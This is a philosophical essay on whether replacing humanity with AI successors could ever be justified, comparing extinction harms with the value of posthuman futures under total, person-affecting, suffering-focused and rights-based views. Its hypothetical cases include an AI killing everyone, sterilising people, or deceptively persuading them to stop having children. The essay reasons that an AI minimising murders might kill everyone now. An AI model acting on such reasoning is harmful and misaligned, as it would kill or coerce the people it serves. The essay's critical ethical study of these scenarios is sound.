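Physical pain adds little to the total harm if extinction is quick. Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone over a week. If all 8.3 billion people were in agony for that whole week, they would suffer for 159 million person-years, about a two-thousandth of the 332 billion life-years they would lose. For the pain to matter as much as the deaths, a day of agony would have to be as bad as about 2,000 ordinary days are good. That may be true of the worst torture. In a year-long famine, a day of suffering would only have to be as bad as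 40 ordinary days are good.

The amount of grief depends on the order in which people die. Suppose half of humanity died in the first month and the rest a year later. If people everywhere have about nine close relatives, as in the American estimate, survivors would spend that year mourning four or five of them on average.

Torres thinks that extinction could also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters usually don't, and calls this the "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis". In hard times people comfort one another by saying that it isn't the end of the world, and they would lose that comfort if they knew it was. People who expect to die in an ordinary war or epidemic can still hope that their children, their town or at least somebody will survive. Torres traces the idea back to Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826), in which Lionel Verney outlives everyone else in a pandemic and suffers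 terrible loneliness.

The thesis matters most to people who, like Torres, think that extinction is bad mainly because of what happens as people die out. Torres imagines the same kind of catastrophe killing 10 billion people in two worlds, one with a population of 11 billion and the other with 10 billion. Victims in the second world may suffer more before they die if they know that nobody will survive, and Torres thinks this would make the second catastrophe worse. On this view, the lack of survivors doesn't in itself make it worse.

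This extra suffering comes from what people believe, so an AI that struck without warning would cause none of it, and a false alarm could cause a great deal even if nobody died. A government that knew extinction was unavoidable might therefore be tempted to keep it secret, but that would deny people the chance to decide how to spend their remaining time.

### Scheffler's two scenarios

Scheffler's thought experiments give some support to Torres's thesis. In one, the doomsday scenario, an asteroid destroys the Earth thirty days after your death, and your children and friends die violently. Scheffler accepts that their deaths alone would horrify people even if the rest of the world survived, so the scenario doesn't show how much people care about humanity's future in general.

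His infertility scenario removes that problem. Everyone now alive can live out a normal life, but no more children will be born, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, James's characters lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature, and suffer from lassitude, depression and "a perpetual disabling headache". Apart from its cause, the scenario is very close to case 2, in which an AI or its owners sterilise the population.

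Scheffler thinks many of our projects would matter less to us, meaning that we would see weaker reasons to pursue them, care less about how they went, and doubt that they were worthwhile. He thinks a project is especially vulnerable if it may take a long time to succeed, or if its value lies in benefiting many people over a long time. Cancer research is vulnerable for both reasons, because a cure may take generations to find and there would soon be no patients to use it. Scheffler is less sure about art and scholarship, which have no such practical aim but usually need an audience. By this reasoning, a dinner with friends should keep its appeal, because its value doesn't depend on succeeding in the distant future or benefiting future people.

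One objection is that people already cope with knowing they will die. As teaching notes from Pomona College point out, this knowledge saddens most of us but doesn't make us despair. Scheffler thinks the contrast with how we would react to humanity's extinction shows us something about what we value, because someone who dies with a book half written can still hope that others will finish it or read it. But people also know that humanity will end eventually, and cancer researchers still go to work. They would be discouraged by an end soon enough to make their work useless. A researcher who found a cure a century before the last death would still have saved many people, so a slow replacement should damage fewer projects than a fast one, at least at first.

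Another objection is that nobody knows how people would react. Scheffler concedes that his conjectures may be unreliable and can't be verified. He also speaks only for people who share his attitudes, primarily those who don't believe in life after death, which leaves out much of humanity. James's novel illustrates the conjecture but isn't evidence for it. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, doubted that the loss of interest would spread as far as Scheffler expects. Frankfurt thought comfort, pleasure and other things we value for their own sake could keep their value. People might also replace their lost projects with ones that need no future, such as caring for one another.

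Knowing that humanity was about to end would probably cause some extra distress, but a general collapse of motivation is only a guess, too speculative to quantify and add to the life-years.

### The last generation

The last people alive would also have practical problems. If births stopped today, everyone alive in 2091 would be 65 or over. Only 10.6% of the world's population is that old now, and even in Europe the share is only 21.4%. Without machines to do the work, people in their seventies would have to grow the food, repair the power lines and nurse people in their nineties.

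Benatar wants humanity to die out through childlessness, but Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) quotes him admitting that the "final people" will "suffer much" unless humanity ends quickly. He suggests a "phased extinction", in which people keep having some children for a while so that the population shrinks gradually. He believes that every birth harms the child, but thinks that creating these children might be justified because it could spare other people a miserable end.

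At today's rate, about 4 billion babies are born every 30 years. If births stopped now, the last generation would be the roughly 4 billion people born since the mid-1990s. If births instead halved every 30 years and stopped after five more generations, the last generation would contain only about 125 million people, but this would require nearly 3.9 billion additional births. By Benatar's standard, phasing out births is better than stopping them now only if being in the last generation is much worse than being born in the ordinary way. Phasing also might not help the last 125 million people, who would still grow old with nobody younger to look after them.

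An objection published in Quillette is that Benatar treats the final population as uniform. Some people would suffer more than others. A rich country could recruit the last young nurses from a poor one, and people with savings could pay for care that others went without. An average for the last generation would not show these differences.

Artificial successors could solve some of these problems. Shiller expects them to keep the last humans company, and they could also farm, nurse and supply electricity until the last person died, which would make phased extinction much less necessary. But Shiller assumes that people are willing to have artificial children and get on well with them. In case 2, the machines nursing a dying woman might be the ones that had sterilised her. They might give her excellent physical care, but it would be strange to offer their company as consolation for the children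 they had prevented her from having.

### Why large death tolls feel small

Few people can feel the difference between a disaster that kills eight million people and one that kills eight billion. Psychologists call this scope neglect, and use "psychic numbing" for the weakening of empathy as the number of victims grows. Torres observes that three murders feel different from four, whereas 1,984,723 war deaths feel the same as 1,984,724, though each pair differs by one death. The philosopher Günther Anders thought that people could build weapons whose effects they could not imagine, and called this the Promethean gap.

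In a 1992 experiment, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. On average, people offered $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as at most about 2% of all migrating birds, so some people may have reasonably decided that the problem was minor whichever number they saw.

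People can be insensitive to the number of human lives at stake. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) asked participants how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk and 100,000 when 290,000 were. Participants seem to have judged the institute largely by the proportion of people it saved, although each person had just as much to lose in the larger group.

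Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) gave participants $5 and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. Participants who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced the average to $1.43. But a replication by Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2023), with about a thousand participants, found no such effect.

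None of these experiments asked about extinction, and they can't show exactly how much people underrate eight billion deaths. But they give good reason to distrust a lack of feeling about a very large number. Torres recommends breaking such numbers into smaller ones, thinking of a million deaths as a hundred thousand deaths, then another hundred thousand, and so on. Another way to grasp the number of people alive today is to consider how long it would take to read out all their names, which is 263 years at one name a second without stopping.

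### The harms in each case

The harms in case 1 depend on the method. A slow massacre by drones or disease would involve all six, including a period in which a few survivors hid among the dead. An instant, unexpected killing would involve no pain, fear, grief or last survivors, but people would still lose at least 332 billion years of life, along with their projects and any say in whether they went on living.

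If an AI or its owners prevented births by force (case 2), nobody would have to die early or be in pain. The main harm would be the loss of control over whether to have children. This would fall most directly on the roughly two billion women now aged 15 to 49 and their partners, and later on today's children. People would also lose projects that depended on having a family or a human future, and the last generation would grow old without younger people. They would know for decades what was coming, so the distress that Torres describes could last much longer than in a massacre.

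If people lost their land and income to machines (case 3), loss of control would probably come first, and hunger and early death would follow only if they could no longer afford necessities. If a billion people starved and each lost 40 years of life, the total would be 40 billion life-years, about an eighth of the loss in case 1. If everyone had enough to live on but couldn't afford children, the harms would be closer to those of case 2.

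If an AI persuaded everyone to have no children (case 4), people would choose to give up their hopes of a family. If the persuasion were honest, the remaining harms would mostly be those of the last generation, including the regret of anyone who changed their mind too late. If the AI deceived or manipulated people, they would also lose control, even if they felt content and never found out.

If people freely chose artificial heirs (case 5), the harms would be smallest. The population would shrink over several generations, much as in Benatar's phased extinction, and the machines could look after the old. Some people might still be lonely or grieve for the end of humanity, but this would result from their own choices and those of people around them.

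If an AI made case 1 painless by killing people in their sleep, the victims would still lose as many years of life as if they had died in pain, though someone who cared only about suffering would have little left to object to. A slower method, such as putting a tasteless contraceptive in the water, would let everyone now alive die of old age, but it would still take the decision whether to have children away from billions of people. If the AI reduced births gradually, over four generations instead of one, it would take that decision away from their children and grandchildren too.

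## Comparing those harms with the value of a posthuman future

A transition that harmed everyone alive could still make the world better on balance if the successors' lives were good enough. The comparison needs three quantities:

net value of replacement = S − H − T

S is the expected value of the successors' future, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the successors have a 10% chance of a future worth 1,000 units and a 90% chance of one worth nothing, S is 100. H is the expected value of the future humanity would otherwise have, and T is the harm of the transition to people alive at the time. H covers only people born later, because T already includes the years that living people would lose.

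The benefit of replacement is S − H, the value of the successors' future minus the value of the future humanity would otherwise have had. This can be small even when S is enormous. If the successors' future is worth 1,000 units and humanity's would have been worth 900, replacement adds only 100, before subtracting the harm of the deaths. People who argue for replacement tend to focus on S. Faggella, for example, imagines AI spreading the flame of consciousness across the universe, but he would need to compare that with the consciousness humans might spread themselves. Humanity's future may also include artificial minds. If people would have built the same happy machines and lived alongside them, the machines' happiness counts in both S and H, so it isn't a benefit of replacement.

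H can also be very low. In Lavazza and Vilaça's scenario, a slow disaster is about to end the species whatever anyone does, so almost any successors with good lives would be a gain. Shiller does compare the two futures, arguing that land and energy would support better lives if people used them for artificial creatures. But people would get part of that benefit if they made some artificial creatures and kept having children.

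### Torres's three positions

Philosophers disagree about which of these terms matter. Torres sorts their views into three groups.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process of going extinct is bad, so only T counts. Further-loss views hold that being extinct is also bad, because the world would lose happiness, art, science or unfinished projects, so H counts too. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, perhaps because human lives contain too much suffering or because people do too much damage to other species. On these views, H is negative, or at least lower than the value of a world without people. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing, and they need not think that the outcome they prefer is good. Knutsson, for example, thinks an empty world would be the best possible one but doesn't call it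 good.

Torres uses a two-worlds case to distinguish equivalence theorists from further-loss theorists. A catastrophe kills 10 billion of the 11 billion people in World A and all 10 billion people in World B. If the victims suffer equally, equivalence theorists think the two catastrophes are equally bad, while further-loss theorists think the one in World B is much worse because nobody survives to continue humanity. Torres also pictures a graph of how bad a catastrophe is as the death toll rises. The line climbs until the last person dies, then levels off for equivalence theorists, jumps for further-loss theorists and falls for pro-extinctionists.

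Neither world has successors to humanity. Suppose that in World C all 10 billion people die and conscious machines take over. Equivalence theorists would judge the human deaths as they did before. Further-loss theorists would disagree with each other, depending on what they think the world has lost. Machines could make up for lost happiness, but not for lost friendships between people or family celebrations. Pro-extinctionists would also disagree with each other. Benatar would presumably object to creating conscious machines, as he does to having children, while an environmentalist's judgment would depend on what the machines did to the forests.

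### How other people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Parfit's claim that most people see a greater difference between peace and a war with survivors than between that war and one that kills everyone. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, and those who chose the difference between 80% and 100% were classed as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

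Some groups saw different versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, and in another it made people sterile. A third included a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
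|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without prompting, most members of the public judged as an equivalence theorist would. They gave H much more weight after hearing how good the future could be. But the utopian version changed several things at once, as it also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Among American participants, responses to the sterility version did not differ significantly from responses to the unaltered version. Schubert and colleagues did not ask about successors, so their results can't show whether people would think happy machines made up for the loss.

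They suggest that people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully, because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to see it that way. Later experiments cast some doubt on how much instruction would change people's priorities. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 to 2024 in which 66% to 70% of American and Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, 6% to 9% thought it would be good, and the rest thought it would be neither.

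The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. When asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become society's top priority, Americans gave a median answer of 30% and Chinese participants 40%. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching some Americans to multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. The training neither lowered the chance they required nor made them give extinction more priority over issues such as healthcare. Whether these people are making a mistake or rejecting this way of setting priorities, a supporter of replacement who relies on expected value can't assume that most people already reason that way.

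### How many lives the future could hold

Published estimates of the number of future people differ by more than 40 orders of magnitude, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about where people will live and whether they will have biological bodies. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, estimated 500 trillion by assuming a constant population, lives of about 100 years, and a survival time of ten million years, which he considered typical for a successful species. These figures imply a population of about five billion, roughly the world's population when he wrote. He concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction than for a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions.

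Settling other planets would allow far more people to live. In a passage published online as *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom supposes that a tenth of stars have a planet that people could inhabit, and that each such planet supports a billion people for a billion years. If spacecraft could reach 10^20 stars, these planets would support 10^35 lives of a century each.

The largest estimates assume digital people, who live in computer simulations on planet-sized machines powered by stars. Torres cites figures of 10^45 such people per century in the Milky Way and at least 10^58 in the universe. The first figure seems to be the total for all centuries, because Greaves and MacAskill reach 10^45 by multiplying 10^34 lives per century by 10^11 centuries. The second figure comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom estimated that a civilisation could perform at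 least 10^85 computations with the stars within its reach, and that simulating a human brain might take 10^17 computations per second. A life of 100 years would then take about 3 × 10^26 computations, so 10^85 would be enough for more than 10^58 lives.

In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry (2021) considers a range of scenarios, from a humanity that stays on Earth to one limited only by physics. For each, he multiplies how long it might last by the number of lives per century. According to a summary of his report, the expected total is about 10^30 lives, or 10^28 if one is very pessimistic about the larger scenarios.

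These are mostly estimates of what humanity and its creations could achieve, so they apply to H as much as to S. Anyone who assigns 10^58 lives to the successors but only 500 trillion to humanity has to explain why people could never leave Earth or create digital minds themselves.

Even modest risks can shrink the estimates. If a civilisation has a 1% chance of destroying itself each century, it will last about 100 centuries on average. Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people assumed 100,000 centuries, so it would fall to 500 billion. Machines might face a lower risk because they don't catch diseases, or a higher one because a single software fault could affect all of them.

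### The total view: one example

Suppose an AI kills everyone, as in case 1, and T is the 332 billion life-years estimated earlier. If humanity would otherwise have had Sagan's 500 trillion people, each living 100 years, H is 50 quadrillion life-years. Let each of these years be worth one unit on average.

Suppose also that the successors stay on Earth for the same ten million years but are 100 times as numerous, which gives them 5,000 quadrillion life-years. A good year for a conscious machine is worth one unit, a bad year is worth minus one, and a year of running an unconscious machine is worth nothing. For simplicity, suppose that the machines are either all conscious or all unconscious, and that if they are conscious, their lives all go well or all go badly.

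The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The values are in quadrillions of units. T is about 0.0003 on this scale, too small to affect the rounded results.

| Assumptions | S | H | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of consciousness; if conscious, 75% chance of good lives | 1,250 | 50 | +1,200 |
| Consciousness falls to 5% | 125 | 50 | +75 |
| Consciousness falls to 1% | 25 | 50 | −25 |
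| Consciousness 50%, good lives 50% | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Consciousness 50%, good lives 40% | −500 | 50 | −550 |
| As in the first row, but good lives probably contain little except pleasure | −100 | 50 | −150 |
| As in the first row, but humanity would probably create digital minds too | 1,250 | 1,450 | −200 |

The first result starts with 5,000 multiplied by the 50% chance of consciousness and by 0.5, the average value of a conscious year (75% minus 25%). That gives 1,250, and subtracting 50 for humanity's future leaves 1,200.

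A lower chance that the machines are conscious makes S smaller but not negative. S becomes negative if the chance that their lives go well is below 50%, because creating a vast population of miserable machines is worse than creating none. If the chance of good lives is 75%, the optimistic estimate, replacement does more good than harm as long as the chance of consciousness is above about 2%. If the chance of good lives is 50%, replacement does more harm than good even if the machines are certain to be conscious.

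The sixth row concerns whether the machines keep anything we value besides pleasure. Finneron-Burns argues that how we define humanity depends on what we value about it. Someone who values love, knowledge and achievement might think a machine that felt constant mild pleasure and did nothing else had a rather poor life. The row uses an assumed 80% chance that the machines' good lives would be like that, in which case each good year counts as a tenth of a unit. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, would reject this adjustment and use the first row.

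In the last row, humanity has a 70% chance of creating an equally large digital population, with a 90% chance that the digital people's lives would go well if they were conscious. This adds 1,400 to H, which makes replacement a loss even though S hasn't changed. These probabilities are invented, like the others, but a supporter of replacement needs to estimate them. If humans probably wouldn't create such minds, or would treat them worse than the successors would treat themselves, the result could turn positive again.

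The successors' future could be worth more than humanity's even if their lives were worse than people's. If the machines were certain to be conscious but each year of their lives was worth only 2% of an average human year, S would still be 100, twice the value of humanity's future. The total view similarly implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers reject the total view for this reason. Others accept the conclusion, arguing that people can't imagine such large numbers and that rival theories have implications just as strange.

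### Whether successors would be conscious and have good lives

No survey has asked experts about artificial beings that had replaced humanity. The nearest evidence comes from *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in areas such as AI, philosophy and forecasting. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

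The median participant thought there was a 90% chance that digital minds were possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone would create one. The median estimate for the first being created was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Many expected that within five years of the first, digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contained too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

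The 73% figure is the chance that some digital mind will exist, not the chance that a given population of successors would be conscious. An AI that wiped out humanity might have goals unrelated to consciousness, or unconscious machines might do its work with fewer resources. Participants were also divided over whether people would create digital minds on purpose. Their median estimate was that 37% of the digital minds existing a decade after the first would be deliberate creations. If consciousness appears as a by-product, the machines may not have been designed to be happy.

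Of the 52 participants who answered a question about welfare, 20% expected digital minds to have negative welfare overall in the first decade. Most of the others expected it to be neutral or positive, and the average was 4.4 on a scale where 4 was neutral and 7 strongly positive. Optimists pointed out that designers could make digital minds happy, and that the minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid suffering. Pessimists worried about painful training, dull work and owners who cared only about usefulness. AI successors would have no human owners, which removes one reason for pessimism, but they might still exploit one another.

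Two other surveys included questions about consciousness in AI. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) cites one by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, in which 6% of respondents said that some current AI systems are conscious and 39% said that some future ones will be. Respondents couldn't say that they didn't know, so some who left AI off their lists may have been unsure. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 were between 25% and 30%, in line with Caviola and Saad's medians of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

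These are opinions, and nobody knows how to settle the question. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes an attempt to combine the evidence under competing theories of consciousness, weighting each theory by how plausible experts find it. In the model, the evidence strongly supports consciousness in chickens and very strongly supports it in humans. It counts against consciousness in large language models, but not decisively. Humanity's successors might have a very different design, so this result is little evidence about whether they would be conscious.

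*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reports Jeff Sebo and Robert Long's argument that people should extend moral consideration to an AI system if it has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious. That chance is a reason to take care with a machine that already exists, but a much weaker reason to create billions of such machines, because machines that might be conscious might also suffer.

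Digital minds are also hard to count. Caviola and Saad considered telling participants how to count them but couldn't find a suitable criterion. If a million computers run identical copies of a happy program, there may be a million happy minds or only one mind running in a million places. On the total view, S could differ by a factor of a million depending on which count is correct.

### Person-affecting and suffering-focused verdicts

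On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist. In its usual form, this view does not count the happiness of new beings as a reason to create them. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the view as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On this view, neither S nor H counts in the example, and killing everyone is a loss of 332 billion life-years with no offsetting benefit.

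The size of the successor population does not change this result. But the view gives much less support to humanity's survival if nobody dies early. If an AI persuaded everyone to have no children, as in case 4, and the last generation lived comfortably, a person-affecting theorist might find nothing to regret. The view's defenders also have to explain why creating tortured machines would make an outcome worse if creating happy ones can't make it better. One answer is Roberts's loss distinction thesis, under which a tortured machine's loss matters because the machine exists, while the loss to a happy machine that is never created does not.

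Suffering-focused views give priority to reducing suffering, and the strictest versions count nothing else. If suffering takes up the equivalent of 5% of human life-years, humanity's future would contain 2.5 quadrillion units of suffering. In the table's first row, the machines have a 12.5% chance of being conscious and miserable, so their future contains 625 quadrillion units of expected suffering. Judged by suffering alone, replacement is far worse than letting humanity continue, although the same assumptions make it an enormous gain on the total view.

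Killing everyone would reduce total suffering only if the chance of conscious, miserable machines were below about one in 2,000. A strict suffering-focused theorist would therefore prefer successors that felt nothing, though Shiller would consider such successors worthless. If the machines certainly felt nothing and the killing were quick, the theorist would have to call this an improvement. Traditional utilitarians face a similar difficulty with Knutsson's Suboptimal Earth case.

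Less extreme versions still count happiness but give suffering more weight. In the first row, the machines are three times as likely to have good lives as bad ones. If a year of misery counted three times as much as a year of happiness, S would fall to zero.

### When tiny probabilities outweigh eight billion deaths

The machines in that example stayed on Earth. On the largest estimates of how many lives the universe could hold, the total view can favour replacement even if success is almost impossible. Suppose killing everyone would give the successors a one in a trillion trillion (10^−24) chance of filling the universe with 10^58 happy lives. The expected number of happy lives would be 10^34, more than a trillion trillion for every person killed.

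But the same arithmetic can also count against replacement. If humanity, left alone, had two chances in a trillion trillion of creating those lives, killing everyone would reduce the expected number of future lives by 10^34. Longtermists usually make this kind of calculation to argue for preventing extinction. Whether it supports replacement depends on a tiny difference between two probabilities, and nobody has evidence precise enough to estimate either.

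Critics call this reasoning fanatical. In decision theory, a view is fanatical if it ranks a tiny chance of a sufficiently better outcome above any guaranteed outcome, however good. In Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to keep his word, he can promise enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

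Hayden Wilkinson replies in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that fanaticism is hard to avoid. Suppose you could swap a certain benefit for a 99.9% chance of one a thousand times as large. That seems a good trade, and so does a second swap on similar terms. After about 23,000 swaps, you would have about one chance in ten billion of an inconceivably large benefit. Someone who thinks this final gamble is worse than the original benefit must either refuse one of the swaps or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

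One way to refuse is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but this has two problems. If everyone ignored risks smaller than one in a million, a company could expose each of eight billion people to a separate one-in-two-million risk of death and ignore about 4,000 expected deaths. The threshold would also do little to protect humanity from people who are confident about successors, because someone who thinks replacement has a 10% chance of producing 10^45 good lives isn't relying on a tiny probability.

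Another objection is that the estimates are too unreliable to justify killing anyone. They depend on guesses about engineering millions of years ahead, and whoever makes them can choose assumptions that produce the desired answer. Longtermists reply that much smaller numbers are enough. If humanity stays on Earth and has Sagan's 500 trillion descendants, a one-percentage-point change in the chance of that future is worth five trillion lives, about 600 times the number of people alive today. But if humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction each century, the same change is worth only five billion lives, fewer than would be killed. Modest estimates therefore don't settle the question, and someone who rejects the astronomical ones can reasonably give T much more weight than it had in the table.

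Torres objects that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable containers of value. In the view Torres attributes to them, a person matters only as a place where well-being occurs, so a computer that held more well-being would be a better container. Chappell's utilitarian values each person separately and so avoids that attitude, but would still accept replacing all eight billion people with enough successors.

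### Deciding between the theories

Most people are not certain which of these theories is right, so they need a way to decide despite that. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend one method, called maximising expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is how strong a reason the theory gives for choosing it. For each option, you multiply its choiceworthiness under each theory by how likely you think that theory is to be true, then add up the results. You choose the option with the highest total.

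Suppose you give the total view a 1% chance of being right and a person-affecting view 99%. In the first row of the table, replacement scores plus 1,200 quadrillion on the total view, which becomes plus 12 quadrillion when multiplied by 1%. It scores minus 332 billion on the person-affecting view, which barely changes when multiplied by 99%. The expected benefit is therefore more than 36,000 times the expected harm, even though you are almost sure that replacement would be terrible. The benefit would still be larger if you gave the total view only a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

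The total view dominates because its scores grow with the number of possible future lives, while the person-affecting view's scores can't exceed what living people have to lose. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord show in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that this happens quite generally when populations are large. Even someone who thinks the total view is probably false ends up acting much as that view, or a similar one, recommends.

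Other theories that produce large scores can offset the total view. Under a suffering-focused view, the same replacement scored about minus 622 quadrillion. If you had 2% credence in that view and 1% in the total view, the two would roughly cancel out. Your decision would then depend on a few percentage points of credence in theories you considered unlikely, and the theory you believed would hardly affect it.

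The calculation also assumes that a unit of value means the same in every theory. A person-affecting theorist might object that eight billion deaths are as bad as anything can be on that view, and so should count as much as the total view's worst outcome. One could rescale the scores so that the choice matters equally under each theory. With only two options, the one a theory favored would score plus one and the other minus one. The theory with 99% credence would then easily outweigh the theory with 1%. Critics object that rescaling removes real information, because some theories do imply that more is at stake than others.

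In 2009, Bostrom suggested an alternative in which you imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. Suppose the total view has 30 delegates, a person-affecting view has 50 and a suffering-focused view has 20. A motion to kill everyone and replace them with happy machines would lose by 70 votes to 30, however many machines the 30 delegates expected. But those delegates could offer their votes on other matters, and in exchange the majority might agree to fund research on how to give digital minds good lives.

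A simple majority could ignore everyone else, so Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, although the option with the most votes would actually win. If the total view held 51 seats, its delegates would act as if they had a 49% chance of losing, and might accept a compromise that spared everyone alive. But the rule also helps a minority with an extreme proposal. The 70 delegates who opposed the killing would bargain as if it had a 30% chance of going ahead, and might concede a great deal to get the motion withdrawn. Bostrom did not specify exactly how the delegates would negotiate, so two people with the same credences could imagine different deals.

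## Whether large enough benefits could justify violating rights

Even if the successors' future would be far better than humanity's, killing all living people to bring it about would infringe their right not to be killed. It might not violate that right, however, if the benefit justified the killing. Nozick thought that benefits to others don't justify killing someone, though he left open a possible exception for catastrophes. Other philosophers who believe in rights accept that exception, and consequentialists generally think that a large enough benefit could justify killing anyone.

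### Side constraints and the utility monster

Nozick contrasted side constraints, which limit what each person may do, with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations. Under a utilitarianism of rights, someone should murder one person to prevent two other murders, whereas a side constraint against murder forbids this.

The difference matters in case 1, in which an AI kills everyone. People commit roughly 450,000 murders a year. At that rate, there would be nine billion murders over 20,000 years, more than the number of people alive today. An AI that aimed to minimise murders over the whole future might therefore kill everyone now to prevent later murders, but a side constraint would forbid it from doing so.

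Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism is the "utility monster", a being that gets "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose" (quoted in an introduction to his work by Essential Scholars, 2022). If a bowl of rice gave a hungry child 10 units of well-being and the monster 1,000, a utilitarian would have to give the rice to the monster. The utilitarian would also have to give it the child's medicine, and eventually everything that kept people alive.

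Nozick thought this conclusion absurd, but the monster resembles what some supporters of artificial successors hope to build. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), call such beings "super-beneficiaries". For example, a machine that thought a thousand times as fast as a person might have a thousand years of experience in a single year.

Parfit thought the utility monster a weak objection because nobody can imagine its life, which would have to be millions of times as worth living as anyone else's. But he pointed out that the objection also works with a huge population in place of the monster. Shiller's happy machines could be such a population, even if each had a life only somewhat better than ours, because there could be so many of them.

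In *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), Richard Arneson objects to Nozick's argument for constraints. The fact that people lead separate lives may show that nobody is entirely available for other people's use, but Arneson argues that it doesn't follow that nobody is available to any extent. Most of us think, for example, that a passer-by should phone for an ambulance even if it makes him late. If Arneson is right, the separateness of persons supports a strong constraint against killing but doesn't show that the constraint is absolute.

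Nozick didn't claim that side constraints are absolute. He wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether people may violate them to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Even if they may, it would be odd to call a world of reasonably happy people a horror because happier machines could have replaced them.

### Thresholds and disasters

Threshold deontologists hold that violating rights can be permissible when enough is at stake. The philosopher Tyler Cook, who calls this view moderate deontology, describes a threshold of bad consequences beyond which people may break a moral constraint to prevent something worse. For instance, one murder might be permissible if it would prevent a million comparable murders.

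McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks most people believe something like this, even if they say that human beings are inviolable. He argues that absolute prohibitions are arbitrary. Suppose torture is absolutely prohibited. The mildest act that counts as torture will be only very slightly worse for its victim than some act that doesn't count. An absolutist may allow the milder act to prevent a great catastrophe but must forbid the torture, even to prevent a vastly worse one. McMahan thinks such a small difference can't matter that much.

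Critics make a similar charge against thresholds. If killing one innocent person is permissible to save 1,000 others, why not to save 999? Defenders usually reply that the threshold is vague, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. Larry Alexander raised a harder puzzle in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). If 999 people are in danger and the threshold is 1,000, someone could apparently make the killing permissible by first putting one more person in danger. A threshold deontologist could answer that people may not count dangers they have created for this purpose, but the threshold itself doesn't explain this additional rule.

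Cook also responds to Saul Smilansky, who argued that only absolutists are deontologists and that a view with thresholds is really pluralism, a mixture of duties and consequences. Whatever the view is called, its defenders still have to specify which consequences count towards the threshold.

Cook and McMahan both write about preventing bad consequences. McMahan writes that sacrificing an innocent person can be permissible only if it is necessary to prevent a substantially greater harm to many others. For the sake of argument, he sets the threshold at about 1,000 people saved from wrongful killing for each person sacrificed. Killing eight billion people would then have to save eight trillion, far more than there are to save. There might eventually be more than eight trillion successors, but killing people in order to create them wouldn't save them from anything. On this understanding, the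 benefits of replacement don't count towards the threshold, however large they are.

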